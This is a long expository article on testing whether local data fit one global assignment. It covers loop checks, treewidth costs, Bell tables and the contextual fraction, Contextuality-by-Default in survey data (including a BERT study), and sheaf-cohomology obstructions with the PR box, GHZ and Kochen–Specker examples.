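| Check | Flipped labels caught | Average loop checks on a consistent network |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents or pairs | 0% | 0 |
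| All loops of up to 3 links | 18.3% | 1.1 |
| All loops of up to 4 links | 43.8% | 4.0 |
| All loops of up to 6 links | 66.2% | 14.6 |
| Randomly sampled loops | 94.5% | 4.2 |
| Spanning forest | 100% | 4.2 |

A common shortcut, converting every record to a standard form and comparing the results, also caught no errors, because it shows whether two records are equivalent but discards the translation between them. Checking short loops finds a flipped label only if one of those loops contains it. Checking random loops did well with the same number of checks as the spanning forest, but caught only 76.7% of the errors on the hardest network. None of the methods raised a false alarm. Because Heng planted the errors, the 0% and 100% detection rates confirm the theorem but don't measure how often such errors occur in real systems.

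### What exact checking costs

Reversible translations are easy to check because one agent's value determines all the others. Most constraints only narrow the possibilities, so an exact check may have to consider many combinations. One can avoid considering all the variables at once by merging parts into larger ones until the result is acyclic, listing the combinations each larger part allows, and pruning the lists along the join tree.

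For a ring of 100 agents, the larger parts can be the triples {A₁, A₂, A₃}, {A₁, A₃, A₄} and so on up to {A₁, A₉₉, A₁₀₀}. Every pair of neighbours on the ring is in one of these triples, and the triples form a chain. If each agent makes a yes-or-no choice, each of the 98 triples has eight combinations, which gives 784 in total, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for the whole ring.

*Treewidth* is one less than the number of variables in the largest merged part, when parts are merged to keep that part as small as possible. It is 1 for a chain of pairs and 2 for a ring. For n variables with d possible values each and treewidth w, Heng gives the amount of computation for an exact check as roughly n · dʷ⁺¹, which grows linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with the treewidth. If each agent has 100 possible values, a chain of 100 agents requires 99 lists of at most 10,000 combinations each,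 or just under a million in all. Five agents with a constraint between every two require a single list of up to ten billion combinations.

A coordinator can make pairwise checks sufficient, but those checks may still take a lot of computation. If the coordinator holds thirty yes-or-no fields, its list may contain about a billion combinations.

Heng cites results by Martin Grohe and Dániel Marx showing that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no general method can largely avoid this exponential dependence on treewidth, though methods for special kinds of constraint can. For example, ten fully linked agents have treewidth 9, but checking their translations takes only 36 comparisons.

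Counts can be harder to check than possibilities. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) shows that, for any fixed list of parts, checking whether sets of possible values fit together takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. Checking whole-number counts also takes polynomial time if the parts are acyclic, but it is NP-complete if they are cyclic, which almost certainly rules out a fast general method. It is NP-complete even for the triangle, where the task is to decide whether a three-way table of whole numbers exists with given two-way totals.

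## Testing whether one global assignment fits all the parts

If the parts have no join tree, a global section may not exist even when every pair of parts agrees, so one has to search for it directly. Abramsky and Brandenburger turn this search into a calculation. They designed it for quantum physics, where no experiment can observe the whole, but it needs only a list of parts and the statistics for each, so it works equally well on surveys or software tests.

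### The Bell table

In Alice and Bob's experiment, each measures one of two particles, and every measurement gives 0 or 1. The parts, which physicists call contexts, are again the four pairs of one measurement by Alice (a or a′) and one by Bob (b or b′). Repeating the experiment many times gives a probability for each pair of results in each context, with Alice's result written first.

| Part | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
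|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| a, b′ | ⅜ | ⅛ | ⅛ | ⅜ |
| a′, b | ⅜ | ⅛ | ⅛ | ⅜ |
| a′, b′ | ⅛ | ⅜ | ⅜ | ⅛ |

Quantum theory predicts exactly these numbers for a certain pair of entangled particles when each experimenter's two measurement directions are 60 degrees apart.

The parts {a, b} and {a, b′} overlap in a. Alice gets 0 with probability ½ + 0 = ½ in the first and ⅜ + ⅛ = ½ in the second. The other overlaps agree in the same way, so the four rows form a compatible family. Physicists call this agreement *no-signalling*, because if Bob's choice between b and b′ changed Alice's statistics, he could use it to send her a message.

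A global section would be a probability distribution over the 16 possible lists of results for a, a′, b and b′, and it would have to restrict to all four rows. Each list fixes a result in advance for every measurement, like a set of instructions that the particles carry. The particles might instead share a hidden state that gives only the probability of each result, with Alice's and Bob's results independent given that state. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that any table such states can explain also has a global section. So if a table has no global section, neither kind of explanation works, and the table is contextual.

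The reviewers' triangle has no quantum counterpart. If experimenters can make any two of three ideal quantum measurements together, they can make all three together, so the simplest quantum examples need a ring of at least four measurements.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

The quickest way to show that this table has no global section comes from Abramsky and Hardy (2012), in *Logical Bell Inequalities*. Consider one condition for each row:

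a = b, a = b′, a′ = b, a′ ≠ b′.

The first three conditions imply that a′ = b′, which contradicts the fourth, so no list of results satisfies all four. If there were a global section, the probabilities that the conditions fail would therefore add up to at least 1, and the probabilities that they hold would add up to at most 3. In the table, the conditions hold with probabilities 1, ¾, ¾ and ¾, which add up to 3.25, so there is no global section.

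The same argument shows that if N conditions cannot all hold, their probabilities sum to at most N − 1. The limit of 2 for the three agents who differ with probability ¾ was the case N = 3. Abramsky and Hardy prove that a slightly more general form of this argument produces every inequality with rational coefficients that holds for all data with a global section.

The total of 3.25 does not contradict logic, because Alice and Bob test only one condition in each run. The limit of 3 follows only if each run also has definite results for the two measurements that nobody made.

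### The linear program

For an arbitrary table, one can let a computer search for suitable conditions or for the global section itself. Give each of the 16 lists an unknown weight w, and write the results in the order a, a′, b, b′. Each entry in the table then gives one equation. Four lists have a = 0 and b = 0, so the first entry requires

w₀₀₀₀ + w₀₀₀₁ + w₀₁₀₀ + w₀₁₀₁ = ½.

There are 16 such equations, and a global section is a solution in which no weight is negative. Finding one is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that existing software solves efficiently. The left-hand sides depend only on the parts, so a modeller can set them up once and reuse them for any data.

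Four of the equations are enough to show that the Bell table has no solution. A list with a = 0 and b = 0 contributes to the entry for a′ = 1 and b = 0 if its a′ is 1, and to the entry for a = 0 and b′ = 1 if its b′ is 1. If neither is 1, it contributes to the entry for a′ = 0 and b′ = 0. Each of these three entries is ⅛, so the lists with a = 0 and b = 0 have a total weight of at most ⅜, but the table requires ½.

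### The contextual fraction

Whether a global section exists is a yes-or-no question, but some tables come much closer to having one than others. Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017), in *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, therefore ask how much of the data a single set of weights can explain. They change each equation into an inequality and

maximise the sum of all the weights w,

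subject to w ≥ 0 and, for each entry, the weights of the lists that match it adding up to no more than the entry.

The maximum is the noncontextual fraction, and 1 minus this is the *contextual fraction*, which is 0 if there is a global section and can be as high as 1.

For the Bell table, we can give a weight of ⅛ to each of the lists 0000, 1111, 0001, 1110, 0100 and 1011. The lists with a = 0 and b = 0 are 0000, 0001 and 0100, and their weights total ⅜, which is within the limit of ½. The totals for the other entries are also within their limits. The six weights add up to ¾, so they account for ¾ of the data.

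No other choice of weights can account for more of the table. Every list fails at least one of the four conditions, so the total weight cannot exceed the total probability that the table gives to failures. That probability is 0 in the first row and ¼ in each of the other three, which adds up to ¾. The contextual fraction is therefore exactly ¼.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program that finds the best bound on the first, so the same kind of upper bound is available for any table. Abramsky and colleagues use the dual to prove that the contextual fraction equals the largest violation of any such inequality, as a share of the largest violation arithmetically possible. Here the sum exceeds its limit by 0.25 and could exceed it by at most 1, since four probabilities cannot add up to more than 4. The program can therefore return both the fraction and an inequality that anyone can check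 by hand.

The noncontextual fraction also limits what Alice and Bob can do with their particles. Suppose a referee sends each of them a random bit that determines which measurement they make. They win if their results are equal, except when both bits are 1, in which case the results must differ. If they share only lists of results fixed in advance, they lose at least ¼ of the time. Abramsky and colleagues prove that the failure rate in computations of this type is at least the noncontextual fraction times the lowest failure rate possible without contextuality. For the Bell table, this bound is ¾ × ¼ = 3⁄16, which is exactly how often Alice and Bob lose.

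Merging several measurement results into one can lower the contextual fraction, sometimes to zero, but never raise it. Combining independent contextual systems does raise it, because their noncontextual fractions multiply. Two separate Bell tables, each with a noncontextual fraction of ¾, have a combined noncontextual fraction of ¾ × ¾, and so a contextual fraction of about 0.44.

### Three grades of contextuality

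In some tables, one can find the conflict without knowing any probabilities. The next table lists only the possible results in two examples. One is based on an example by the physicist Lucien Hardy. The other is the Popescu–Rohrlich (PR) box, in which every possible result has probability ½.

| Part | Possible in the Hardy model | Possible in the PR box |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 11 |
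| a, b′ | 01, 10, 11 | 00, 11 |
| a′, b | 01, 10, 11 | 00, 11 |
| a′, b′ | 00, 01, 10 | 01, 10 |

In the Hardy model, a and b can both be 0. But if a = 0, the second row requires b′ = 1, and if b = 0, the third row requires a′ = 1. The last row rules out a′ = b′ = 1. So although a = b = 0 happens in some runs, no list of all four results that fits the table includes it. Other lists fit, such as a = 1, a′ = 0, b = 1, b′ = 0.

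No list fits the PR box. The four conditions are the same as before, but each now holds with certainty, so their probabilities add up to 4.

Abramsky and Brandenburger use such examples to distinguish three grades of contextuality. A table is *probabilistically contextual* if no probability distribution over complete lists reproduces it. It is *possibilistically contextual* if some possible result belongs to no complete list that fits the table, and *strongly contextual* if no complete list fits. Each grade implies the ones before it.

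| Example | Highest grade | Possible results that belong to a fitting list | Lists that fit | Contextual fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell table | probabilistic | 14 of 14 | 8 of 16 | 0.25 |
| Hardy model | possibilistic | 12 of 13 | 5 of 16 | about 0.18 |
| PR box | strong | 0 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 1 |

The three reviewers' reports are strongly contextual, while the agents who differ with probability ¾ reach only the first grade.

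A higher grade does not always mean a larger contextual fraction. For the Hardy table, the fraction depends on how often a = b = 0 occurs. *On the computational complexity of detecting possibilistic locality* (Simmons, 2016) gives this probability as about 0.09 for Hardy's own construction. The part of a table that the best weights leave unexplained is always strongly contextual. When each party has two measurements with two possible results, the only strongly contextual tables are PR boxes, up to relabelling. No list can account for a = b = 0, so all of its probability comes from a PR box, in which it has probability ½. The PR box must therefore make up about 0.18 of the data, less than in the Bell table.

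The PR box obeys no-signalling, but quantum physics cannot produce it. Quantum physics does reach the highest grade with three experimenters, in the GHZ example, named after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger. Each experimenter measures X or Y and gets 0 or 1. If all three measure X, the number of 1s is always even. If one measures X and the other two measure Y, the number is always odd. If a list gave a result for all six measurements, adding up the 1s over the all-X part and the three mixed parts would give an odd total. But each measurement occurs in exactly two of those parts, so the total must be even, and no such list can exist.

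The two higher grades depend on some results being impossible, which no finite experiment can establish. Abramsky and Hardy avoid this problem by rewriting the Hardy model as four conditions, at most three of which can hold together: a and b are both 0, a and b′ are not both 0, a′ and b are not both 0, and a′ and b′ are not both 1. The last three are certain in the ideal table, so the four probabilities sum to 3 plus the probability of the first. Hardy's value for that probability is 0.09, so the sum stays above 3 as long as the supposedly impossible results have a combined probability below 0.09.

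### What the test costs

If n experimenters each choose from k measurements with l possible results, the table has (kl)ⁿ entries, but there are lᵏⁿ complete lists. For two experimenters with ten yes-or-no measurements each, there are 400 entries and about a million lists, which a computer can handle. With fifty measurements each, there are 10,000 entries and 2¹⁰⁰ lists, too many to write down.

A cleverer method cannot avoid this growth in general. Simmons cites a 1991 proof by Itamar Pitowsky that the probabilistic question is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The question remains hard when only possibilities are considered. Abramsky and Brandenburger show that a table is strongly contextual exactly when a certain constraint satisfaction problem has no solution. The problem's variables are the measurements, and its constraints are the possible results on each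 part. Abramsky concludes that deciding whether a global section exists is NP-complete in general.

The second grade, possibilistic contextuality, is easy to test when there are two experimenters and each measurement has two possible results. It then always takes the form of Hardy's pattern, so it is enough to check every choice of two measurements on each side. With ten measurements each, that means 2,025 checks. The problem becomes NP-complete if one experimenter's measurements can have three results. Abramsky, Gottlob and Kolaitis had already shown in *Robust Constraint Satisfaction and Local Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* that detecting such hidden lists is intractable, and Simmons settled the last cases between the easy and hard ones.

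Simmons's proof turns logic puzzles into tables. Each of Alice's two-result measurements stands for a true-or-false variable, and each of Bob's three-result measurements stands for a clause such as "x or y or not z". Bob's result picks out a term that makes the clause true. A pair of results is impossible in the table if Alice's value makes Bob's term false. A complete list of results that fits the table is then a solution to the puzzle. These tables obey no-signalling, but quantum physics cannot produce all of them, so the problem might be easier for quantum data. Data from software or people are not limited to the tables that quantum physics can produce.

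Some large systems remain tractable despite the general result. A simple formula handles parts arranged in a ring, and the merging method works when the treewidth is small. For other cases, researchers have looked for partial tests that need less computation, such as the cohomological test in Abramsky, Mansfield and Barbosa (2011), *The Cohomology of Non-Locality and Contextuality*.

### When the data disagree on the overlaps

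So far the statistics have matched on every overlap. If they differ on an overlap, there is no global section, and comparing the two parts that share it is enough to show this. Physicists call this disagreement signalling. To detect contextuality in such data, one has to separate the effect of signalling from any further conflict.

Data about people almost always signal, meaning that the distribution of answers to a question changes with the other questions asked. In an example from *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues, 2018), survey respondents may say they like chocolate more often if the other question is about fear of pain than if it is about visits to the dentist. Finite samples also create small differences even when the underlying probabilities are equal. *Contextuality and Noncontextuality Measures and Generalized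 Bell Inequalities for Cyclic Systems* (2019) argues that a small enough difference of this kind should not change whether a system counts as contextual.

*Contextuality-by-Default*, a theory by the psychologist Ehtibar Dzhafarov and others, treats the answers to the chocolate question in the two surveys as two separate variables. The parts then share nothing, so a global section always exists and testing for one could never fail. The theory's test is instead based on how often the two answers could match. If 50% say yes in one survey and 75% in the other, the answers could match for at most 75% of respondents. The theory calls the difference in percentages a direct influence. A system is contextual if, given the statistics within the parts, the answers must differ more often than the direct influences require. *Context-Content Systems of Random Variables* (2015) reserves the word "contextuality"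 for this excess.

Basieva and colleagues tested the idea on 6,192 people. In one experiment, participants chose two courses of a meal for a fictional Alice, who wanted one high-calorie and one low-calorie dish. Some chose a starter and a main course, others a main course and a dessert, and the rest a dessert and a starter. Changing the other course on offer shifted the share who chose the high-calorie option by only 0.2 percentage points for the starter and 0.7 for the main course, but by 31 for the dessert.

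Suppose that every participant had a separate answer for each course in each pairing. If each course got the same answer in both of its pairings, the three courses' answers would all have to differ from one another, which is impossible with two options. At least one course's answer must therefore change between its pairings, so the three probabilities of a change must add up to at least 1. The direct influences account for only 0.002 + 0.007 + 0.311 = 0.32, so the data are contextual.

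For any ring of n yes-or-no measurements, code the results as +1 and −1. For each part, let E be the average product of its two results. Let S be the largest value of ±E₁ ± E₂ ± … ± Eₙ with an odd number of minus signs. For each measurement, take the difference between its average results in the two parts that contain it, ignoring the sign, and let Δ be the sum of these differences. The system is contextual exactly when

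S − (n − 2) − Δ > 0.

The excess is 3 − 1 − 0.64 = 1.36 for the meals and 2.5 − 2 − 0 = 0.5 for the Bell table, so the Bell correlations would remain contextual with any amount of signalling below Δ = 0.5. According to *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (Shavit, 2026), half the excess equals the contextual fraction calculated after the data are adjusted to remove the signalling. This fraction is 0.68 for the meals and 0.25, as before, for the Bell table.

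Five of the six experiments by Basieva and colleagues showed contextuality. In the sixth, where participants matched coloured figures, the choices changed so much between pairings that direct influences could explain everything. Earlier experiments on human judgement had mostly shown no contextuality after correcting for direct influences. The later ones showed it partly because the survey software rejected any answer that broke Alice's rule, which fixed S at its maximum. The contradiction was therefore built into the instructions, as in the three reviewers' checks, and the only open question was whether the direct influences were large enough to explain it.

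The choices may also have influenced each other even when such data are contextual. Each participant saw both courses on one screen and had to consider one when choosing the other. Contextuality-by-Default counts an influence as direct only if it changes the overall percentages. Physicists can place Alice and Bob so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time, but a survey has no such barrier.

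Different ways of correcting for signalling can give very different results. *Corrected Bell and Noncontextuality Inequalities for Realistic Experiments* (2023) keeps the contextual fraction but raises the threshold above zero for data that signal. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, applied this type of correction and Contextuality-by-Default to BERT, a language model from 2018. They generated 51,966,480 versions of a sentence pattern with ambiguous pronouns and used BERT's probabilities for the nouns that each pronoun could refer to. With the raised threshold, 77,118 versions (0.15%) counted as contextual, compared with 36,938,948 (71%) under Contextuality-by-Default. A claim that a language model's outputs are contextual therefore means little unless it specifies the correction. Lo and colleagues also found that contextual cases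 were more common when the two nouns had similar meanings, likely because BERT gives near-synonyms similar probabilities regardless of the surrounding words, which leaves little signalling to correct for.

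## Calculating the cohomological obstruction

Searching directly for a global section can take exponential time. Cohomology replaces the search with a calculation, which subtracts one part's data from another's wherever the two overlap and tests whether adjusting the data on the parts can remove the differences. The calculation is simplest when the data are already numbers, such as clock readings.

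### Three clocks

Suppose someone compares three clocks in pairs. Clock 1 is 3 seconds ahead of clock 0, and clock 2 is 4 seconds ahead of clock 1, so clock 2 must be 7 seconds ahead of clock 0. If the third comparison gives 8 instead, no set of readings for the three clocks is consistent with all three comparisons.

Draw the clocks as the vertices of a triangle and the comparisons as its edges. A *0-cochain* is one number for each vertex, here the readings x = (x₀, x₁, x₂). A *1-cochain* is one number for each edge, here the reported differences c = (c₀₁, c₁₂, c₀₂). The *coboundary map* δ turns readings into differences:

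δx = (x₁ − x₀, x₂ − x₁, x₂ − x₀).

The task is to find readings x with δx = c. For c = (3, 4, 7), one solution is x = (0, 3, 7).

H⁰ consists of the readings with δx = 0, meaning that all three clocks agree. It is one-dimensional and describes the freedom left in any solution, since moving all the clocks forward by the same amount changes none of the differences.

H¹ consists of all possible reported differences, with two reports counting as the same if they differ by δx for some readings x. To calculate it, add up the differences around the loop:

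ℓ(c) = c₀₁ + c₁₂ − c₀₂.

The last sign is negative because the loop returns from clock 2 to clock 0. Any actual readings x give ℓ(δx) = 0. Conversely, if ℓ(c) = 0, the readings (0, c₀₁, c₀₁ + c₁₂) produce c. The loop sum therefore completely determines the class of c in H¹, which is also one-dimensional.

The loop sum is 0 for (3, 4, 7) and −1 for (3, 4, 8), so the second report has a nonzero obstruction class. (3, 4, 8) has the same class as (0, 0, 1) because they differ by (3, 4, 7), which real clocks could produce. Resetting the clocks can move the one-second discrepancy from one edge to another but cannot remove it.

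Motta and colleagues do this calculation for three agents and point out that sensor calibration and currency exchange have the same form. For currencies, the numbers on the edges are the logarithms of the exchange rates. If the loop sum is not zero, a trader can profit by converting money around the loop in one direction or the other. *Categorical Diffusion of Weighted Lattices* (2025) derives the same condition for a network of any size. If the starting clock reads x, following the offsets around a loop gives x = x + h, where h is the loop sum, and this has a solution only if h = 0.

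### The exact criterion for linear problems

Other linear problems need only a more general coboundary map. In a cellular sheaf of vector spaces, an edge e from u to v compares the data at its ends after restriction:

(δx)ₑ = ρᵥ(xᵥ) − ρᵤ(xᵤ),

where ρᵤ and ρᵥ are the restriction maps. If the model includes filled-in triangles, the next coboundary map takes data on edges to data on triangles:

(δc)₀₁₂ = c₁₂ − c₀₂ + c₀₁,

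again after restriction. Applying one map after the other always gives zero, since (x₂ − x₁) − (x₂ − x₀) + (x₁ − x₀) = 0. Edge data with δc = 0 are *cocycles*, and edge data of the form δx are *coboundaries*. H¹ is the space of cocycles, with two counting as the same if they differ by a coboundary. The groups H², H³ and so on follow the same pattern in higher dimensions.

Motta and colleagues state that if the demands c satisfy δc = 0, then some x meets them exactly when their class is zero. This holds because the class is, by definition, zero exactly when c = δx for some x. Demands with δc ≠ 0 cannot be met, because every δx is a cocycle.

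The criterion applies to particular data, so the group H¹ alone does not determine whether a given set of demands can be met. On the empty triangle H¹ is nonzero, yet the clocks can satisfy (3, 4, 7). On the filled triangle H¹ is zero, yet the clocks still cannot satisfy (3, 4, 8), which now fails the condition δc = 0 and so has no class in H¹. Motta and colleagues also prove that if H¹ is nonzero, every set of demands that can be met is arbitrarily close to one that cannot. For example, on the empty triangle, changing the 7 in (3, 4, 7) to 7.001 makes the demands impossible to meet. When measurements are noisy, researchers therefore need to know how large the disagreement is, and they use a matrix called the sheaf Laplacian to measure it.

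The answer can also depend on which numbers are allowed. Take the earlier example in which A, B and C are numbers and the last check compares A with −C. Let the demands be B − A = c₁, C − B = c₂ and A + C = c₃. Substituting the first two into the third gives

A = (c₃ − c₁ − c₂) / 2.

If A can be any real number, there is always exactly one solution, so H¹ is zero. If A must be a whole number, a solution exists only when c₃ − c₁ − c₂ is even, so H¹ has two elements, one for each parity. *Precision-Graded Cohomology and Arithmetic Persistence for Network Sheaves* (2025) studies networks like this, where measurements differ by calibration factors. Its results depend only on the product of the factors around each of a set of independent loops, and in this example that product is −1.

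### A single loop as proof of failure

When no clock readings can produce the reported differences, there is always a short proof of this, and the same holds for other quantities compared by ordinary subtraction. The proof consists of a weight for each edge, chosen so that the total weight entering each vertex equals the total leaving it. If each edge's difference is multiplied by its weight, the results always add up to zero for differences between actual readings. If they don't add up to zero for the reported differences, no readings could have produced them.

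Motta and colleagues prove that the smallest such proof is always a single loop. Any current of this kind splits into currents around simple loops that use the same edges. If the whole current gives a nonzero total, at least one of these loops does too. The contradiction needs every comparison in that loop, because removing one leaves a chain, and a chain of clocks can satisfy any differences. As with translations, a connected network has |E| − |V| + 1 independent loops to check.

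The loop narrows down where the fault is, and overlapping loops can narrow it down further. For example, we can add a clock 3 that is 2 seconds ahead of clock 2 and 9 seconds ahead of clock 0, and keep the faulty reading of 8.

| Loop | Sum of differences |
|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 2 → 0 | 3 + 4 − 8 = −1 |
| 0 → 2 → 3 → 0 | 8 + 2 − 9 = 1 |
| 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 0 | 3 + 4 + 2 − 9 = 0 |

If only one comparison is wrong, it must be the one between clocks 0 and 2, because the outer loop contains all the others and an error in any of them would have made its sum nonzero. Three clocks form only one loop, so a nonzero sum could equally come from any of the three comparisons. If two or more comparisons are wrong, we may not be able to identify them even in the larger network, because errors on the outer loop can cancel.

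An exact test must include every comparison that lies on a loop. Motta and colleagues prove this for the triangle. Suppose a test ignores one edge, and consider two reports. In the first, all three differences are 0. In the second, the difference on the ignored edge is 1 and the other two are 0. The test gives the same result for both reports, but only the first is consistent. A test can ignore comparisons that lie on no loop, because some setting of the clocks always satisfies them.

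### From sets of possibilities to integers

The three reviewers' reports are sets of allowed combinations, which cannot be subtracted in the same way. Abramsky and colleagues, in their 2011 paper on cohomology, therefore give each allowed combination an integer weight, which can be negative. The report on {A, B} allows only 00 and 11, so data there have the form p·00 + q·11 for any integers p and q. Restricting to an overlap adds the weights of combinations that agree on it, as with probabilities.

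The method tests one local combination at a time and asks whether it could be part of a global section. For the combination 00 on {A, B}, the steps are:

1. From each of the other parts, choose a possible combination that agrees with 00 on the agents it shares with {A, B}. Such a combination always exists because the reports match on the overlaps. Here the choices are 00 on {B, C} and 01 on {A, C}.
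2. Subtract the choices on each overlap. They agree about A and B. About C, the B–C choice has the value 0 and the A–C choice has the value 1, which leaves the difference 1·(C = 0) − 1·(C = 1).
3. Try to remove this difference by changing the weights on the other parts. The changes must leave the weight of every value of A and B as it was, so that the tested combination stays fixed.

The last step fails for the reviewers. Adding p·00 + q·11 on {B, C} adds p to the weight of B = 0 and q to the weight of B = 1, so p and q must both be 0. The same is true on {A, C}. No nonzero change is allowed, so the difference over C remains.

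The differences from the second step define an element of *relative H¹*, a version of H¹ built only from weights that become zero when restricted to the tested part. This element is the obstruction class of the tested combination. Relative H¹ is necessary because subtracting the chosen combinations from one another makes the differences a coboundary, so their class in ordinary H¹ would always be zero. The choices made in the first step do not affect this class, because switching from one choice to another is an allowed change.

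Abramsky and colleagues prove that the class is zero exactly when every part can be given integer weights that agree on all overlaps, with weight 1 on the tested combination and 0 on every other combination in its part. If allowed changes can remove the differences, subtracting those changes from the chosen combinations leaves weights that agree everywhere, and the tested part is unaffected. Conversely, if weights that agree everywhere exist, subtracting them from the chosen combinations gives exactly the changes that are needed. (This assumes that the parts form one connected system, since separate systems can be tested separately.)

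A combination with a nonzero class belongs to no global section. *Cohomology and the Algebraic Structure of Contextuality in Measurement Based Quantum Computation* (Aasnæss, 2020) gives a one-line proof. If a global section contains the combination, we can assign weights on each part, with 1 for the global section's own combination there and 0 for all the others. These weights agree on every overlap because they come from one assignment, so the class must be zero.

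No global section exists if every possible combination on a single part has a nonzero class, since any global section would have to contain one of those combinations. On {A, B}, the class of 11 is nonzero for the same reason as that of 00, so the calculation proves that the reviewers' requirements conflict. Negative weights earlier made it possible to combine the reviewers' probabilities, which gave ½ to both 00 and 11. They do not help here because the test gives one combination a weight of 1 and the other 0.

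### The equations for the Popescu–Rohrlich box

In practice, one can skip the differences and look directly for weights that agree. The PR box has two possible results on each of its four parts, so there are eight weights to find.

| Part | Weight of each possible result |
|---|---|
| a, b | p for 00, q for 11 |
| a, b′ | r for 00, s for 11 |
| a′, b | t for 00, u for 11 |
| a′, b′ | v for 01, w for 10 |

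On each part, only one possible result has a given value for a given measurement, so each overlap makes pairs of weights equal. Four of these equations are enough:

- p = r, because both are the weight of a = 0;
- r = w, because both are the weight of b′ = 0;
- w = u, because both are the weight of a′ = 1;
- u = q, because both are the weight of b = 1.

Together they give p = q. But to test the result 00 on {a, b}, we set p = 1 and q = 0, so the equations give 1 = 0. The other four equations make all eight weights equal, so every other possible result leads to the same contradiction. No result belongs to a global section, which confirms that the PR box is strongly contextual.

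Following the equations once around the ring of measurements gives the opposite of the value first assumed for b. "Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox" (Abramsky et al., 2015) identifies the PR box with the liar cycle of four statements, where assuming that a statement is true and following the cycle around likewise leads to the conclusion that it is false.

### Parity contradictions

In the GHZ example, each of the four relevant parts has four possible results, which gives 16 weights and 12 equations. Each value of a measurement now occurs in two possible results on each part, so the equations relate sums of weights and cannot be solved by following a chain. In 2011, Abramsky and colleagues used a computer to solve the problem modulo 2, recording only whether each weight is even or odd. They found no solution for any of the 16 possible results. Any integer solution would also be a solution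 modulo 2, so no integer solution exists either. The cohomology therefore detects GHZ's strong contextuality.

Their 2015 paper gives a general argument that explains this result without a computer. Suppose that suitable weights modulo 2 exist. The weights on the tested part add up to 1, and because the parts agree on their overlaps, the weights on every other part do too. For each measurement, the weights of the results in which it gives 1 have the same sum in both parts that contain it, so each of the six measurements can be assigned this sum, 0 or 1, as its single value. On the part where everyone measures X, every possible result has an even number of 1s, so the three assigned values add up to 0. On the other three parts, every possible result has an odd number of 1s, so the assigned values add up to the total weight, which is 1. The six values would therefore satisfy all four parity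 conditions, which is impossible.

The same argument applies whenever the results on each part satisfy linear equations that have no common solution. Physicists call this an *all-versus-nothing* argument. Abramsky and colleagues prove that such an argument always gives nonzero classes, and that the equations can use any number system with suitable addition and multiplication. For example, the model known as "box 25" has no parity contradiction but does have a contradiction modulo 3.

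The Peres–Mermin square, which can be realised with two qubits, arranges nine yes-or-no measurements in a three-by-three grid. The parts are the three rows and three columns. Each row must contain an odd number of 1s and each column an even number, so the total for the whole grid would have to be odd when added by rows and even when added by columns. In a computer check modulo 2, every possible result on every part again had a nonzero class.

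A larger example comes from the Kochen–Specker theorem, a result about which values quantum measurements could have had in advance. The example has 18 measurements in nine groups of four. Each measurement belongs to two groups, and exactly one measurement in each group must give 1. This is impossible, because the nine groups would contain nine 1s in total, but that total counts every 1 twice and so must be even. The 2011 paper found that every class is nonzero here too. It also proves a general rule for connected systems that require exactly one 1 in each group. Every class is nonzero if some number divides the count of groups containing each measurement but does not divide the total number of groups. In this example the number is 2, which does not divide 9.

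| Example | Weights to find | Agreement equations | Complete assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR box | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| GHZ | 16 | 12 | 64 |
| Peres–Mermin square | 24 | 18 | 512 |
| 18 measurements | 36 | 36 | 262,144 |

### Why linear algebra is enough

A global section corresponds to a solution of these equations in which one combination on each part has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0. Finding such a solution is the constraint satisfaction problem that Abramsky and Brandenburger describe, which is NP-complete in general. The problem becomes easier if the weights can be any integers. *Limitations of Affine Integer Relaxations for Solving Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2024) observes that calculating these cohomology groups amounts to solving linear equations over the integers.

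Abramsky calculates that if there are K parts with at most M possible combinations each, the problem has at most KM weights and K²M agreement equations, plus M equations that fix the tested combination. All the coefficients are −1, 0 or 1. Standard algorithms solve such systems in polynomial time, and the total time remains polynomial even when the test is repeated for every local combination.

In the earlier example with two experimenters and fifty yes-or-no measurements each, the linear program for the contextual fraction needs 2¹⁰⁰ weights. The cohomological test needs only 10,000, because it gives weights to results on the parts. It does not help if the parts are very large, such as the coordinator's part with thirty yes-or-no fields.

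Weights other than 0 and 1 may solve the equations even when no global section exists, so a zero class does not by itself prove that one exists. In the Hardy model, for example, the class of a = b = 0 is zero even though no complete list contains that result.

For linear requirements, though, the method gives an exact answer. An algorithm by Ó Conghaile, which Abramsky describes, adds it to the earlier procedure, which discards assignments to at most k variables that do not extend to another variable. The algorithm also discards assignments with a nonzero class, and alternates the two steps until nothing changes. If every requirement is a linear equation over a finite number system, and k is at least the number of variables in the longest equation, one round correctly determines whether a global assignment exists. This includes parity requirements on sparse but highly connected networks,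 where the original procedure fails for every fixed k.

### Adaptive quantum computation

Each of these examples uses a fixed list of measurements. In *measurement-based quantum computation*, a classical computer chooses measurements on a prepared quantum system and combines their results. Its later choices can depend on earlier results.

Suppose the classical computer can only add bits modulo 2. It cannot calculate "a or b" by itself, but it can with the GHZ system. The first experimenter measures X if a = 0 and Y if a = 1. The second does the same with b, and the third with a + b modulo 2. If a and b are both 0, everyone measures X and the results add to 0. Otherwise exactly two experimenters measure Y and the results add to 1. The four contradictory parity conditions thus correspond to the four lines of the truth table for "or".

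To calculate "a or b or c", the computer can use a second GHZ system and choose what to measure on it based on the result from the first. The output is then no longer the sum of the results of a fixed set of measurements, so one cannot write down the contradictory equations as before. The physicist Robert Raussendorf had shown that cohomology can detect contextuality in non-adaptive computations of this kind, and had asked whether it could also do so in adaptive ones.

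*Algebraic Paradoxes in Adaptive Quantum Computation* (Abramsky, Barbosa and colleagues, July 2026) treats a whole adaptive procedure, including its rules for choosing the next measurement, as one measurement in a larger model. It shows that a procedure yields contradictory linear equations in this model if it always correctly calculates a function that addition modulo 2 cannot produce, even with a constant added.

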